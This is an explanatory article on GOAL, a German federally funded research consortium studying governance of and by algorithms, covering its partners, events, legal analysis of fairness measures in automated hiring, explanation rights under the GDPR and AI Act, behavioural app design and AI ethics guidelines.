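# GOAL (Governance of and by Algorithms), a German federally funded research project

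## What GOAL was, who ran it and who paid for it

GOAL ("Governance of and by Algorithms", in German *Governance von und durch Algorithmen*) was a German research consortium that studied how algorithms steer people and how law and ethics can govern algorithms. Its five research groups came from law, computer science, ethics, economics and technology assessment, which studies the social consequences of new technology. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) funded the work. Thomas Hoeren, a law professor at the University of Münster, was the consortium's spokesperson. The consortium held its joint events between June 2020 and July 2021, nearly all of them online because of the pandemic.

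### ADM systems and the two halves of the title

GOAL studied algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, which are software that makes decisions about people, or scores or ranks them to prepare such decisions. The Algorithm Accountability Lab, the consortium's group in Kaiserslautern, also counts older expert systems, which follow rules people write by hand instead of learning from data. For systems that do learn, the lab distinguishes two pieces of code. One computes a statistical model from existing data, and the other applies that model to a new case and outputs a class, a score or a place in a ranking. At a bank, the first might find which traits went along with default in old loans, and the second would then score a new applicant. The distinction matters when checking such a system because the second piece of code can work flawlessly and still pass on faults in the old records.

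Katharina Zweig, who heads the lab, explained ADM systems to a general audience in *KI als Dichter und Richter?* ("AI as poet and judge?") (Zweig, 2019). She used the familiar examples of car insurance and SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The SCHUFA score is a good everyday example of governance *by* algorithms, in which algorithms steer people's behaviour or opportunities. A poor score can prevent someone from getting a loan, so people who know this have a reason to manage their bills with the score in mind.

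Governance *of* algorithms runs the other way. It covers the laws, standards, audits and ethical rules by which people control algorithms. An example that touches anyone with a phone is the State Media Treaty, an agreement among the German federal states. As ITM's *German State Media Authorities consult GOAL* explains, the modernised treaty obliges search engines and social networks to be more transparent and not to discriminate. (ITM is the Institute for Information, Telecommunications and Media Law, Hoeren's institute in Münster; the media regulators asked him for an opinion on how to put the treaty into practice.)

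Other researchers make the same distinction. The DFG, Germany's main funding body for basic research, describes an unrelated project of its own as dealing with algorithms both as the subject of governance (they govern) and as its object (they are governed). In practice, the same software is usually both. A credit score, for example, affects people's opportunities, and data protection law limits what the credit bureau may do with their data.

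In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (roughly, "How society can probe algorithmic decisions"), Krafft and Zweig gave a political reason for singling out software, even though clerks and officials have always sorted people. They count algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems as public IT because these systems affect public spaces and people's chances of taking part in society. One of their cases was software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime.

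The Karlsruhe group (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) gave a more detailed answer in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, which covers both systems that decide on their own and systems that only recommend something to a human decision-maker. Their first concern is that an automated decision-making system applies one set of rules to everybody it covers, so a small bias in the data can affect a large part of the population, whereas a single clerk deals with a limited number of people. Some systems also create a feedback loop because the operator records their decisions and retrains the software on them.

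The Karlsruhe paper also discusses opacity, noting that not every algorithm is a black box and that opacity depends on who is looking. A developer can test the software and study its results, so the problem is partly how much effort the developer is willing to put in. An outsider may run into trade secrets. Personalisation also makes comparison difficult, because each customer sees only her own offer. Orwat and colleagues report one argument in favour of software, which is that a programmed rule can serve as evidence of discrimination. They still conclude that the people affected have become less able to notice, prove and contest a bad outcome.

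### The grant

The grant number was 01IS19020, as printed at the foot of ITM's *Summer School vom 23.-24. Juni 2020* (2020), the programme of the consortium's first large event. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge BMBF funding under the number 01IS19020B. The B suggests that the ministry split the award into sub-grants and that Karlsruhe held one of them.

The summer school programme, the Karlsruhe acknowledgement and ITM's accounts of the project's events don't give the total funding, any partner's share, the official start and end dates or the name of the funding programme. These details could be in the Förderkatalog, the federal government's database of grants, or in a final report at the TIB library in Hanover, which collects such reports from publicly funded research. No Förderkatalog entry or final report for GOAL has been found, though both may well exist.

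The events show only roughly when the project ran. The consortium filled a two-day programme in June 2020, so it must have started work earlier. The last dated event that brought the partners together was a lecture on 28 July 2021. The Karlsruhe preprint is dated November 2022, but this is little evidence of when the funding ended, since papers often appear long after a grant is over.

After the April 2021 conference, ITM thanked the BMBF and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for making it possible. ITM did not specify what it was thanking DLR for, but DLR probably administered the GOAL grant. Besides doing its own research, DLR runs a project-management agency (*Projektträger*) that handles research grants for ministries. The FIM-Portal's *Erforschung, Entwicklung und Nutzung von Methoden der Künstlichen Intelligenz in KMU* (2023), an official catalogue entry for a different grant scheme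 on AI in small and medium-sized firms, includes "BMBF", "DLR" and "Projektträger" among its keywords. The agency's website also lists some thirty Franco-German AI projects, but not GOAL, which was not a Franco-German project.

### The five groups

The summer school programme is the best guide to who belonged to the consortium and what each group worked on, because each group had its own block.

| Group | Discipline | Leading people | Task in GOAL |
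|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Information, Telecommunications and Media Law (ITM), University of Münster | Law | Thomas Hoeren (spokesperson), Matthias Haag (managing director of the Münster part) | Regulation of AI in different areas of law; discrimination, patent and liability law |
| Algorithm Accountability Lab (AAL), TU Kaiserslautern | Computer science and its social side | Katharina Zweig, Tobias Krafft, Marc Hauer | Ethical problems of ADM systems and ways to regulate them |
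| Ethics in Information Technology (EIT), University of Hamburg | Ethics and politics of technology | Judith Simon, Ingrid Schneider | Ethics in design; how ethical assessment differs from risk assessment |
| Chair of Macroeconomics, Ruhr University Bochum | Economics | Christina Timko | Features of apps that steer behaviour; the views of app developers |
| Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Technology assessment | Carsten Orwat | Discrimination risks; value judgements in risk-based regulation |

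This account comes from the consortium itself, and no ministry list is available to check it against. It is consistent with one independent source, the acknowledgements by Orwat and colleagues, who thank Schneider and Catharina Rudschies from Hamburg, Timko from Bochum and Hauer from Kaiserslautern. They name nobody from Münster, but Hoeren's role as spokesperson is not in doubt.

The Münster lawyers had the broadest assignment. According to ITM's *Presentation on AI and law at the Think Tank Digitales Münsterland*, three of them, Haag, Yannik Borutta and Johannes Kevekordes, also gave a regional business audience an overview of liability, data protection and intellectual property in AI applications in September 2020.

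The Hamburg group approached algorithms through philosophy and politics. Universität Hamburg's *About EIT* lists surveillance, internet regulation and moral responsibility among the group's topics. Simon also had some influence in national debates. She was vice chair of the German Ethics Council until June 2026 and co-chaired its work on the opinion "Humans and Machines", according to Universität Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*.

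The Karlsruhe team had worked on its topic before GOAL. In 2018 Orwat led a separate study on discrimination by algorithms, funded by the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. According to ITAS's *Risks of discrimination by algorithms*, the study started from the idea that developers embed rules for social interaction in software, which then enforces them automatically. This is close to a definition of governance by algorithms.

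GOAL is most easily confused with FairAndGoodADM, a second BMBF project that Zweig worked on at about the same time, which was based in Kaiserslautern. TU Kaiserslautern's *Wie lassen sich Algorithmen in staatlichen Entscheidungsprozessen einsetzen?* (2021) names three people in charge, Zweig, the political scientist Georg Wenzelburger and the philosopher Karen Joisten. Their subject was narrower than GOAL's. They looked only at ADM systems used by the state, such as software that helps a court estimate the risk of reoffending. They also wrote guidelines, which are not among GOAL's results, for authorities considering buying such a system. The guidelines start with whether any legal, technical or ethical reason rules the system out altogether. They then cover the controls it would need, whether its design suits its purpose, and how it changes decisions once officials work with it. FairAndGoodADM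 held its closing symposium on 19 January 2021, almost three months before GOAL's conference.

### Summer school, expert talks and conference

The summer school took place online on 23 and 24 June 2020. About 50 people attended, according to ITM's *Report from the GOAL-Summer School, 23-24 June 2020*. Each of the five groups gave a lecture, and most then held a workshop, so lawyers spent an hour on app design and computer scientists spent an hour on moral philosophy. Trusted AI, a company Krafft managed while working at the Kaiserslautern lab, supplied the video system.

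The Hamburg block best shows how the mixture was useful. Hauer, from Kaiserslautern, opened it with Carla Hustedt, who ran the Bertelsmann Foundation's project on the ethics of algorithms. They presented a framework from the AI Ethics Impact Group, meant to turn broad ethical principles into something a developer can apply, and the participants practised by placing various processes in a risk matrix. Simon then asked whether technology is neutral at all. After her, Schneider and Rudschies explained how ethics differs from risk assessment and discussed the framework. A matrix that sorts systems by risk is convenient for a regulator, but it does not by itself determine which harms should count, and the Karlsruhe group centred its later work on that gap.

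On the second day, Orwat spoke about discrimination, and his colleagues Jascha Bareis and Anja Folberth spoke about the difficulty of settling on one concept of justice for regulating AI. The Münster team taught last, covering fairness measures, which are statistical tests of whether a system treats groups alike. Hauer helped run those workshops too.

The partners then held a series of internal expert talks, in which they questioned outside scholars. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute gave the first, a lecture on the fairness of algorithmic decisions, on 19 October 2020. There was more to discuss than time allowed, according to ITM's *Expert Talk of the GOAL project with Prof. Sandra Wachter*, and the two sides agreed to stay in touch.

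Karen Yeung, who works at both the law school and the computer science school in Birmingham, followed in December. She went through the European Commission's white paper on regulating algorithms, a forerunner of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. In ITM's *Expert Talk of the GOAL project with Prof. Karen Yeung*, Yeung and the partners concede that many of the problems had no fully convincing solution yet. The Karlsruhe group later thanked her for comments on its paper.

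The third guest, on 18 February 2021, was Nadezhda Purtova of Tilburg University, who works on the economic analysis of data protection law, according to ITM. By then, an institute at Tilburg had consulted Hoeren's group for a Dutch government study on AI regulation.

The largest event was the International AI Conference, held on 8 and 9 April 2021, again online, with about 80 participants. All five groups presented work, but this time outside speakers gave more of the talks than members did. Wachter opened by arguing that the inequality of Western societies inevitably enters the data used in machine learning. Zweig discussed whether withholding protected characteristics such as sex from a system is enough to make it fair.

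Several talks dealt with opacity. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin said it is untrue that AI must be opaque. She argued that designers can make AI far more transparent than human thought, and that the barriers are partly economic and social. Rudschies and her Hamburg colleague Mattis Jacobs described ADM systems as ecosystems of people and technology that keep changing. If they are right, an auditor can learn only a limited amount from reading the code once, however transparent the designer has made it. Reuben Binns of Oxford suggested that regulators, who struggle to investigate harmful algorithms thoroughly, could use algorithmic methods in their own work. They would then be governing algorithms with the help of algorithms, which fits GOAL's title.

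The partners met again on 28 July 2021 for a lecture by Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law, on new technologies in the determination of law. By then, the collaboration between Münster and Kaiserslautern also included a paper, announced by ITM, in which Kevekordes, Hauer and Maryam Amir Haeri examined fairness measures from a legal point of view.

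## Fairness and explanation in automated hiring

European anti-discrimination law mostly concerns how an employer reached a decision. Direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait such as sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a warehouse that only hires people who can lift heavy loads will hire more men, and a judge can examine that requirement and decide whether the job needs it.

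With a neural network, the judge may have no such requirement to examine. Hauer, Kevekordes and Amir Haeri address this problem in *Legal perspective on possible fairness measures*, an August 2021 preprint supported by both GOAL and FairAndGoodADM. They argue that if nobody can reconstruct the decision process, courts will have to judge the results, and the law will then need to define an unfair pattern of results. Fairness measures could supply that definition, but there are more than 20 of them and many contradict each other.

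The paper considers a simple case in which a tool sorts applicants into two classes (invite or reject) and the protected trait has two values. It examines whether each of six fairness measures could define "less favourable treatment", a phrase that Germany's General Equal Treatment Act uses but does not spell out. Since the Act implements four EU directives, the paper also checks each measure against the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The analysis is legal and conceptual, with invented applicants and no tests of real hiring software.

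### Three measures and one set of applicants

GOAL's summer school taught three of these measures. In their formulas, A is the applicant's sex, Y is whether the applicant is qualified (1) or not (0), and Ŷ is whether the tool hires the applicant (1) or rejects them (0). The vertical bar means "given that".

- **Independence:** the tool hires the same share of women as of men. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man).
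- **Conditional independence:** the tool hires the same share of women as of men among people who match on some chosen criterion X, such as a degree. P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = man), for every value x.
- **Equality of odds,** which the paper calls separation: qualified women have the same chance as qualified men, and unqualified women the same chance as unqualified men. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 1 and y = 0.

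Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that hires exactly the qualified people satisfies equality of odds, because it hires all the qualified and none of the unqualified applicants in both groups. But it fails independence, because it hires 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The employer could achieve independence by hiring 50 people from each group, but then at least 10 of the women hired would be unqualified and at least 10 qualified men would be rejected.

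A better tool would not remove this conflict. Let t be the share of qualified people the tool hires and f the share of unqualified people, both the same for men and women, as equality of odds requires. The tool then hires 60t + 40f men and 40t + 60f women. These numbers are equal only if t = f, in which case being qualified doesn't improve anyone's chances. Hauer and colleagues report the general result that independence, separation and a third measure called sufficiency exclude one another except in degenerate cases.

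Conditional independence is a compromise between the two. If 80 of the men and 50 of the women hold a degree that the job legitimately requires, and the tool hires 60% of the graduates of each sex and nobody else, it hires 48 men and 30 women. This violates independence but satisfies conditional independence, because a man and a woman with the same education have the same chance of being hired. Conditional independence also doesn't require the employer to know who is truly qualified, which employers rarely know about people they haven't hired.

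The difficulty is choosing the criterion. If the criterion is a degree that women had less chance to get in the first place, the measure does not detect that disadvantage. If the criterion is very detailed, such as ten possible grade averages, each group may contain only a handful of people, so the percentages mean little. The paper suggests merging the grades into broad bands such as "good" and "bad".

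### Which measures the law could accept

| Measure | What a hiring tool must do | Verdict of Hauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Hire equal shares of men and women | Unsuitable as a definition of equal treatment |
| Conditional independence | Hire equal shares among people who match on a chosen criterion | Possible |
| Separation (equality of odds) | Hire equal shares of the qualified, and equal shares of the unqualified | Possible, with separate steps against structural disadvantage |
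| Sufficiency | Have equal shares of qualified people among those hired, and among those refused | Possible where unequal false positives infringe nobody's rights |
| Individual fairness | Treat similar applicants similarly | Incompatible with EU law |
| Counterfactual fairness | Give the same result if the applicant had been of the other sex | Possible, but it may require a change in the law |

The first argument against independence is that the EU treaties allow special advantages for an under-represented sex only as an exception to equal treatment. If equal shares became the definition of equal treatment, quotas would be the norm, and a qualified man rejected because of a quota couldn't claim that the employer had treated him worse. Drawing on Kant and the German and French constitutions, the paper also argues more broadly that fixed quotas violate a person's freedom to develop their own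 personality. The treaty argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a particular philosophy of freedom.

This conclusion also leads Hauer and colleagues to consider a test used by the EU Court of Justice insufficient for ADM systems. Under the test, a neutral rule that disadvantages considerably more people of one sex is a sign of indirect discrimination. This is close to the independence criterion, but the Court can go on to ask whether the rule is justified. A black box has no visible rule to justify, so the Court would have to decide the case on the statistic alone.

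Separation fits better with the idea that people should get jobs on merit. Its weakness is that it relies on a "ground truth", a record of who was really qualified, which in practice comes from old data. In the example above, the figure of 40 qualified women might come from managers who underrated women for years. A tool that reproduced their judgement perfectly would still satisfy separation. The authors suggest that lawmakers could require developers to remove bias from the data before training, though they concede that nobody can yet do this completely.

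Their treatment of sufficiency is less convincing. They object to it mainly because it allows false positive rates to differ between groups, and they cite COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which wrongly classed Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white defendants. A false positive there can deprive someone of their freedom. They reason that a false positive in a promotion decision only means that an unqualified person is promoted, so sufficiency might be acceptable in that case.

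But sufficiency also allows false negative rates to differ between groups, and false negatives are the errors that hurt applicants. For example, from the same 200 applicants, a tool might hire 60 men, 48 of them qualified, and 20 women, 16 of them qualified. In both groups, 80% of those hired and 30% of those refused are qualified, so the tool satisfies sufficiency. Yet it turns away 12 of the 60 qualified men (20%) and 24 of the 40 qualified women (60%). It's hard to see how a court could call that equal treatment.

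The paper rejects individual fairness, although it seems a natural choice for a legal system built on individual rights. Individual fairness requires someone to define how "close" two applicants are, and with dozens of characteristics no definition is obviously right. The tool then compares applicants with the people who have succeeded before, most of whom belong to the majority. Someone with an unusual but equally useful background looks distant from all of them, so minorities would in effect have to resemble the majority to get hired.

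The paper's main interest is counterfactual fairness, which relies on a causal graph, a diagram of which traits influence which others. In the paper's example, an applicant called Bob gets a score of 0.7. His grades depend on his knowledge and his sex, and his score depends on his grades and his diligence. To test the tool, an analyst works back from Bob's results to his knowledge and diligence, changes his sex to female, and calculates the grades that a woman with the same knowledge would have received. The analyst then runs the tool again with those grades. Strictly, the score must stay the same for Bob and for every other possible applicant, though in practice a regulator could set a tolerance.

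A tool can pass this test only if it corrects for the effect of sex on grades, counting the same grade for more when it belongs to someone from the disadvantaged group. This openly treats applicants unequally within the decision process, which legally looks like direct discrimination, and direct discrimination generally can't be justified. Hauer and colleagues take this as a reason to question the law as well as the measure, because ignoring sex leaves existing disadvantages in place.

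They also admit that many causal graphs can fit the same data, so choosing between them is partly a matter of judgement. They would leave this choice to small expert groups, for example someone from human resources, an equal opportunities officer and a developer, with courts and authorities checking for glaring mistakes. That gives wide discretion to a panel on which the employer's side could easily have a majority.

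### Leaving out the protected trait

An alternative is to withhold everyone's sex from the tool, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. ITM reports that Zweig questioned this approach in her conference talk, using several practical examples.

The main reason for doubt is that other data can stand in for the missing trait. The Lamarr Institute's *The mathematical and ethical challenges of fair AI* gives examples from hiring, including absences that suggest a pregnancy, membership of certain clubs, and hobbies that are less common among men. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men have a year's gap in their CVs. A tool that rejects everyone with a gap will reject six times as many women as men, even if it has no data on anyone's sex. If past employers hired fewer people with gaps, the software can learn this rule from their records without anyone programming it.

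Leaving out the trait can also make the problem harder to find. An auditor can't compare the results of men and women without knowing each applicant's sex. Hauer and colleagues therefore insist that this information be available for checking, whether or not the model may use it to decide. An employer could keep it out of the model by storing it in a separate file that only the auditor sees.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, describe a second objection to unawareness before re-examining the idea. Extra information usually makes predictions more accurate for every group, so withholding a trait might harm everyone, including the people this is meant to protect. Bothmann and colleagues, in *What is Fairness?*, take an approach closer to counterfactual fairness. They imagine a world in which protected traits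 have no causal effects and adjust real data to approximate it. Like Bob's causal graph, this requires someone to decide which effects of sex are unfair and should be removed.

### Objections to the measures

The GOAL paper was an early contribution to work connecting fairness measures with law. Three years later, *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) listed it among a few such works and described the discussion as only starting to attract attention. Much of the discussion since has been sceptical that a formula can replace a judge's assessment.

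Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that the Court of Justice's standards depend too much on context to be turned into a standardised test. They still proposed one statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as common ground between lawyers and industry. It is related to conditional independence, so their proposal is close to the GOAL paper on this point. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, warned that it is often unclear how far technical ideas of bias overlap with legal ideas of discrimination.

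*Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) argues that trying to make hiring software fair can itself be illegal. It relies on two rulings of the Court of Justice. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed an employer to prefer women among equally qualified candidates, provided that each candidate was assessed objectively and that a man could still be chosen because of his particular circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified candidate ahead. According to the 2023 paper, software adjusted for fairness never makes the objective assessment that *Marschall* requires, because the preference is already part of the scoring. The software also doesn't guarantee that a candidate's particular circumstances can override that preference. On this view, the "cost of fairness" includes the loss of individuals' right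 to equal treatment as well as some loss of accuracy.

This is a serious problem for independence. An employer who hires 50 men and 50 women in the example above puts less qualified people ahead of better qualified ones, much as in *Abrahamsson*. The same objection applies to equality of odds when developers equalise error rates by setting different pass marks for different groups, as they often do. A perfect tool would avoid the objection, because it would satisfy equality of odds by hiring exactly the qualified candidates, but real tools make mistakes.

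The 2021 paper partly answers this by advising lawmakers against requiring fairness measures inside AI models and suggesting that authorities or judges use them as indicators when reviewing a tool's results. An auditor who only counts hires and refusals doesn't change anyone's chances. If the count suggests a problem, a person should examine the case. This seems the most defensible use of the measures, although the legal question arises again once the employer has to correct the tool.

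### What a rejected applicant can find out

A rejected applicant does not have the data needed to check a hiring tool for discrimination. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, a claimant must fully prove that she was treated less favourably, though circumstantial evidence is enough to link this to her sex. Hauer and colleagues point out that nobody can prove less favourable treatment without the data behind the model. They propose that a rejected applicant should only have to show the rejection and some sign of a link to her sex. The employer would then have to prove that the tool does not discriminate.

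Even that might fail if the employer bought the tool. The developer may hold the training data, and German civil procedure gives the employer no way to make the developer hand the data over to the court's expert. The employer can formally draw the developer into the dispute and later sue it for the loss, but a developer that values its secrets highly enough can choose to pay damages instead. The authors conclude that private lawsuits are not enough and that public authorities need strong rights to audit. They also want those responsible for an opaque model to explain why a transparent one would not do.

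Another possible source of information is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). At the GOAL conference, Kevekordes and his Münster colleague Hanna Hoffmann examined whether it contains a right to explanation. According to ITM, they argued that people must be able to understand and evaluate the decisions algorithms make about them, and discussed the obstacles to putting such a right into practice. Later that year, the two lawyers published an article on the subject, *Das Right to Explanation* (Hoffmann and Kevekordes, 2021), in a German data protection journal.

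Several parts of the GDPR could support the right. Articles 13 and 14 oblige organisations to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting or obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people ask about it at any time. All three mention "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by machine and lets people contest the ones the law permits, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons.

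The objection is that none of these articles explicitly grants a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Only a recital does, and recitals help to interpret a law but do not create rights. Baum (2019), in *Weshalb wir KI verstehen können müssen* ("Why we need to be able to understand AI"), therefore warned against confusing the right to be informed with a right to explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still held that Articles 13 to 15 give people information about the process but no substantive right to a detailed explanation.

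The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this in February 2025 (C-203/22). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people wouldn't understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

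In *Right to explanation*, Radtke reads the ruling as establishing a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions. This could be very useful to a rejected applicant. If she learns that she would have passed without the gap in her CV, the gap may be a stand-in for her sex, and perhaps the circumstantial evidence she needs. She still wouldn't know how the tool treated the other 199 applicants, so she couldn't calculate any of the fairness measures.

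Employers may reply that Article 22 does not apply because their tool only advises and a recruiter decides. The Court limited this defence in 2023, when it ruled that a SCHUFA score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act limits it further. Stanciu (2025) explains in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* that the article covers decisions with certain significant effects that are based on output from most kinds of high-risk system, including recruitment software. The person affected can demand an explanation of the system's role in the process and of the main elements of the decision. According to Stanciu, the article applies from 2 August 2026.

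Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so lawyers have had to work out what it adds to the GDPR. Slides from the Austrian Research Institute describe it as covering cases that Article 15 of the GDPR misses, such as those without personal data or without a fully automated decision, and recommend assuming that it applies when in doubt. With the ruling and Article 86, applicants have a much firmer answer than Hoffmann and Kevekordes could give in 2021.

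In March 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in a dispute involving the German optician Brillen Rottler that a company may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. An applicant who wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminated against her has a different purpose, but employers may well try to use the ruling against her.

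## App developers and shared responsibility for algorithms

A rejected applicant has rights against the employer or the company that supplied the score. Two of GOAL's groups studied those who build and use algorithms. The economists in Bochum asked app developers how their own values fitted with what their clients wanted. The ethicists in Hamburg asked which of the many organisations behind an algorithm should have the legal duties.

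### How apps steer their users

The Bochum group worked on behavioural design, which means deliberately changing what people do through their surroundings, in this case what they see on a phone. At the 2020 summer school, Timko explained the basics and her colleague Nicholas Schmidt led a workshop on classifying the features that apps use to change behaviour. ITM reports that the session particularly emphasised the dangers.

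Praise is one of the simplest features. When the user does what the developer wants, the app shows an encouraging line or an emoji, a small reward that makes the user more likely to do it again. Rankings work by comparing the user with others. *News App & Responsible Behavioural Design*, the group's project page, describes push notifications as key to forming habits and warns that playful features can make people careless or even addicted.

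Timko now offers a public tool, *Systematics of Behavioural Design Elements*, that sorts almost 100 such features into broad and narrow categories. In *Towards a Consistent Framework for Analyzing Behavioral Design In Smartphone Apps*, Ostrode (2024) describes 91 of them in a "Behavioral Design Map" and applies the map to screenshots from six popular apps. It is unclear how much of either work originated in GOAL. Such lists help designers and regulators recognise these features in an app, but they don't show how strongly any one feature affects people.

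### What the developers told the Bochum group

At the April 2021 conference, Timko presented the group's interviews with software developers. According to ITM, the interviews explored how the developers' values fitted with their clients' expectations and with the business models on the market. They also covered developers' views on the need for regulation and consumer protection, and the risks of steering behaviour, including discrimination.

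The public summaries don't report how many developers there were, how the group chose them or how many held a particular view. A fuller account is probably in *Von Softwareentwicklern über Softwareentwicklung* ("Software developers on software development"), a 2022 chapter by Timko, Schmidt, Malte Niederstadt and Michael Roos in a book that Hoeren co-edited. The chapter covers how bias in development can lead software to influence its users unintentionally.

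The project page quotes two remarks from the interviews. The first is "If nothing is paid, the user is not the client but the traded goods." In the second, a developer says that leaving their project would change nothing because "there will be the next one doing the job". The Bochum group interprets this as moral erosion from one generation of developers to the next, but one remark is thin evidence for that, and it could equally describe an ordinary lack of power at work. Both remarks suggest that appealing to developers' consciences won't achieve much if their clients earn money from users' attention.

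Timko's talk ended with possible safeguards and alternative incentives and business models. ITM doesn't list them, but the group built several safeguards into Whooop, a news app it developed during GOAL, which the project page dates to 2019–2021. Before testing the app, the group surveyed 77 people recruited at the university about their reading habits. In *Studie über die Nutzung von Newsfeed-Reader-Apps als Grundlage für Verhaltensdesign* (2022), Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues recommended transparent filters and at most one or two push notifications a day, and advised against distractions such as gamification and advertising.

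Whooop had three versions. The baseline was a plain grey newsfeed. The second version added rewards, rankings, a reading history, personalised news and push notifications, as a commercial app might, without telling users what these were for. The third had the same features but asked users to consent to them, explained how they worked and let users change the settings. Users could also see what the filtering algorithm was doing and what triggered the notifications.

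*Hooked on Apps* (Timko, Ostrode and Roos, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people with the second version used the app twice as long as people with the baseline. People with the third version used it for less time than the second group but more than the baseline group, and were the most aware that the app was trying to influence them. Because the third version combined several safeguards, the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. Longer use isn't necessarily harmful, since some people may have found more news they wanted to read.

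The experiment also produced some evidence on business models. *The Cost of Captured Attention* describes how Timko and the economist Maja Adena used the app to study whether giving users a choice could reconcile behavioural design with corporate responsibility. Simple explanations and adjustable settings reduced usage time but increased the amount people were willing to pay. This may answer the developer who called users "traded goods", because users who pay are clients. But a company funded by advertising would need to earn more from payments than it lost in advertising revenue, and a higher willingness to pay doesn't guarantee that.

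### Whose values the ethics guidelines contain

Many companies have published ethical principles for AI, which a developer might cite when a client asks for a manipulative feature. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (2021), Rudschies, Schneider and Simon of the Hamburg group compared the contents of 40 AI ethics guidelines from 2016 to 2019, of which 14 came from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies. They acknowledge GOAL funding under the number 01IS19020D.

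They read every document twice and recorded which of 49 principles it mentioned. All the documents were in English, and very few came from the Global South. The table shows some of their percentages, converted to numbers of documents.

| Principle | Public bodies (of 14) | Experts (of 14) | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 |
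| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Being able to contest a decision | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The companies mostly chose principles that the law already protected or that engineers could handle with a technical fix. Public bodies put more weight on democracy and fairness, while experts put more on responsibility and preventing harm. Only one of the 12 company guidelines mentions a user's ability to contest a decision.

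These differences matter because earlier reviews looked for the "core" principles of AI ethics by counting how often each one appeared. Freedom appears in 19 of the 28 public and expert guidelines, or 68%. Adding the company guidelines lowers its share to 19 of 40, just under half, because the mix of documents has changed and not because freedom has become less important. Four earlier reviews had agreed on only one core principle, justice and fairness.

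Rudschies and colleagues suspect that companies avoid principles that would restrict their business, which is plausible, but the count can't prove it. The company guidelines tend to be short and contain fewer principles of every kind, and five of them endorse human rights in general, which include freedom and dignity. With only 12 documents, one company also shifts a result by eight percentage points.

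They propose an open debate in which companies, experts, public bodies and citizens defend their principles on moral grounds, and principles that serve only their proponents' interests are discarded. They don't explain who would organise this debate or how it would restrain a powerful participant. Self-interest is also hard to isolate, since a company may support privacy both because it's right and because customers like it.

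### One system in many hands

Rudschies and Jacobs's conference talk presented ADM systems as ecosystems, an idea that has consequences for the law. Jacobs and Simon explored these consequences in an article on two European Commission proposals, in which they also acknowledge GOAL's grant. The article was published in July 2022, according to the University of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2022).

One of their examples is a system that looks for risk factors in patients' health records. Suppose a technology company supplies software that can process ordinary language. Hospitals provide old records, and doctors label them. A software firm uses these to build a model, which a clinic then runs on its own patients. If the clinic's doctors discover that the model misses warning signs in a small ethnic group, who should have prevented this?

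The cause might be that the old records included very few patients from that group. But finding the cause doesn't settle who should act. The hospitals could add more records, the software firm could adjust the model to compensate, or the clinic could stop using the tool for these patients. Each could reasonably say that one of the others was better placed to solve the problem.

Developers may also lack the information to solve the problem. A software firm can't compensate for a gap in the records unless it knows about the gap, and the hospitals may be unable or unwilling to share details because of data protection rules or business interests. The firm may not even know that a clinic is using its software.

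The system can also change after the sale. If doctors overrule the tool and the clinic feeds their decisions back into it, the tool can learn their mistakes. Doctors who trust the tool too much may also miss its mistakes. A test the software firm ran before the sale may therefore no longer be valid a year later.

The Commission's 2020 white paper would have given each duty to whoever was "best placed" to deal with the risk. GOAL's Münster lawyers objected in 2020 that the white paper didn't explain how to identify that party, though the approach seems to suit a complicated network. Jacobs and Simon consider one test, which assigns the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They conclude that it can work in individual cases but not as a general rule. Authorities would have to examine the relationships behind each system, and everyone involved would have an incentive to blame someone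 else.

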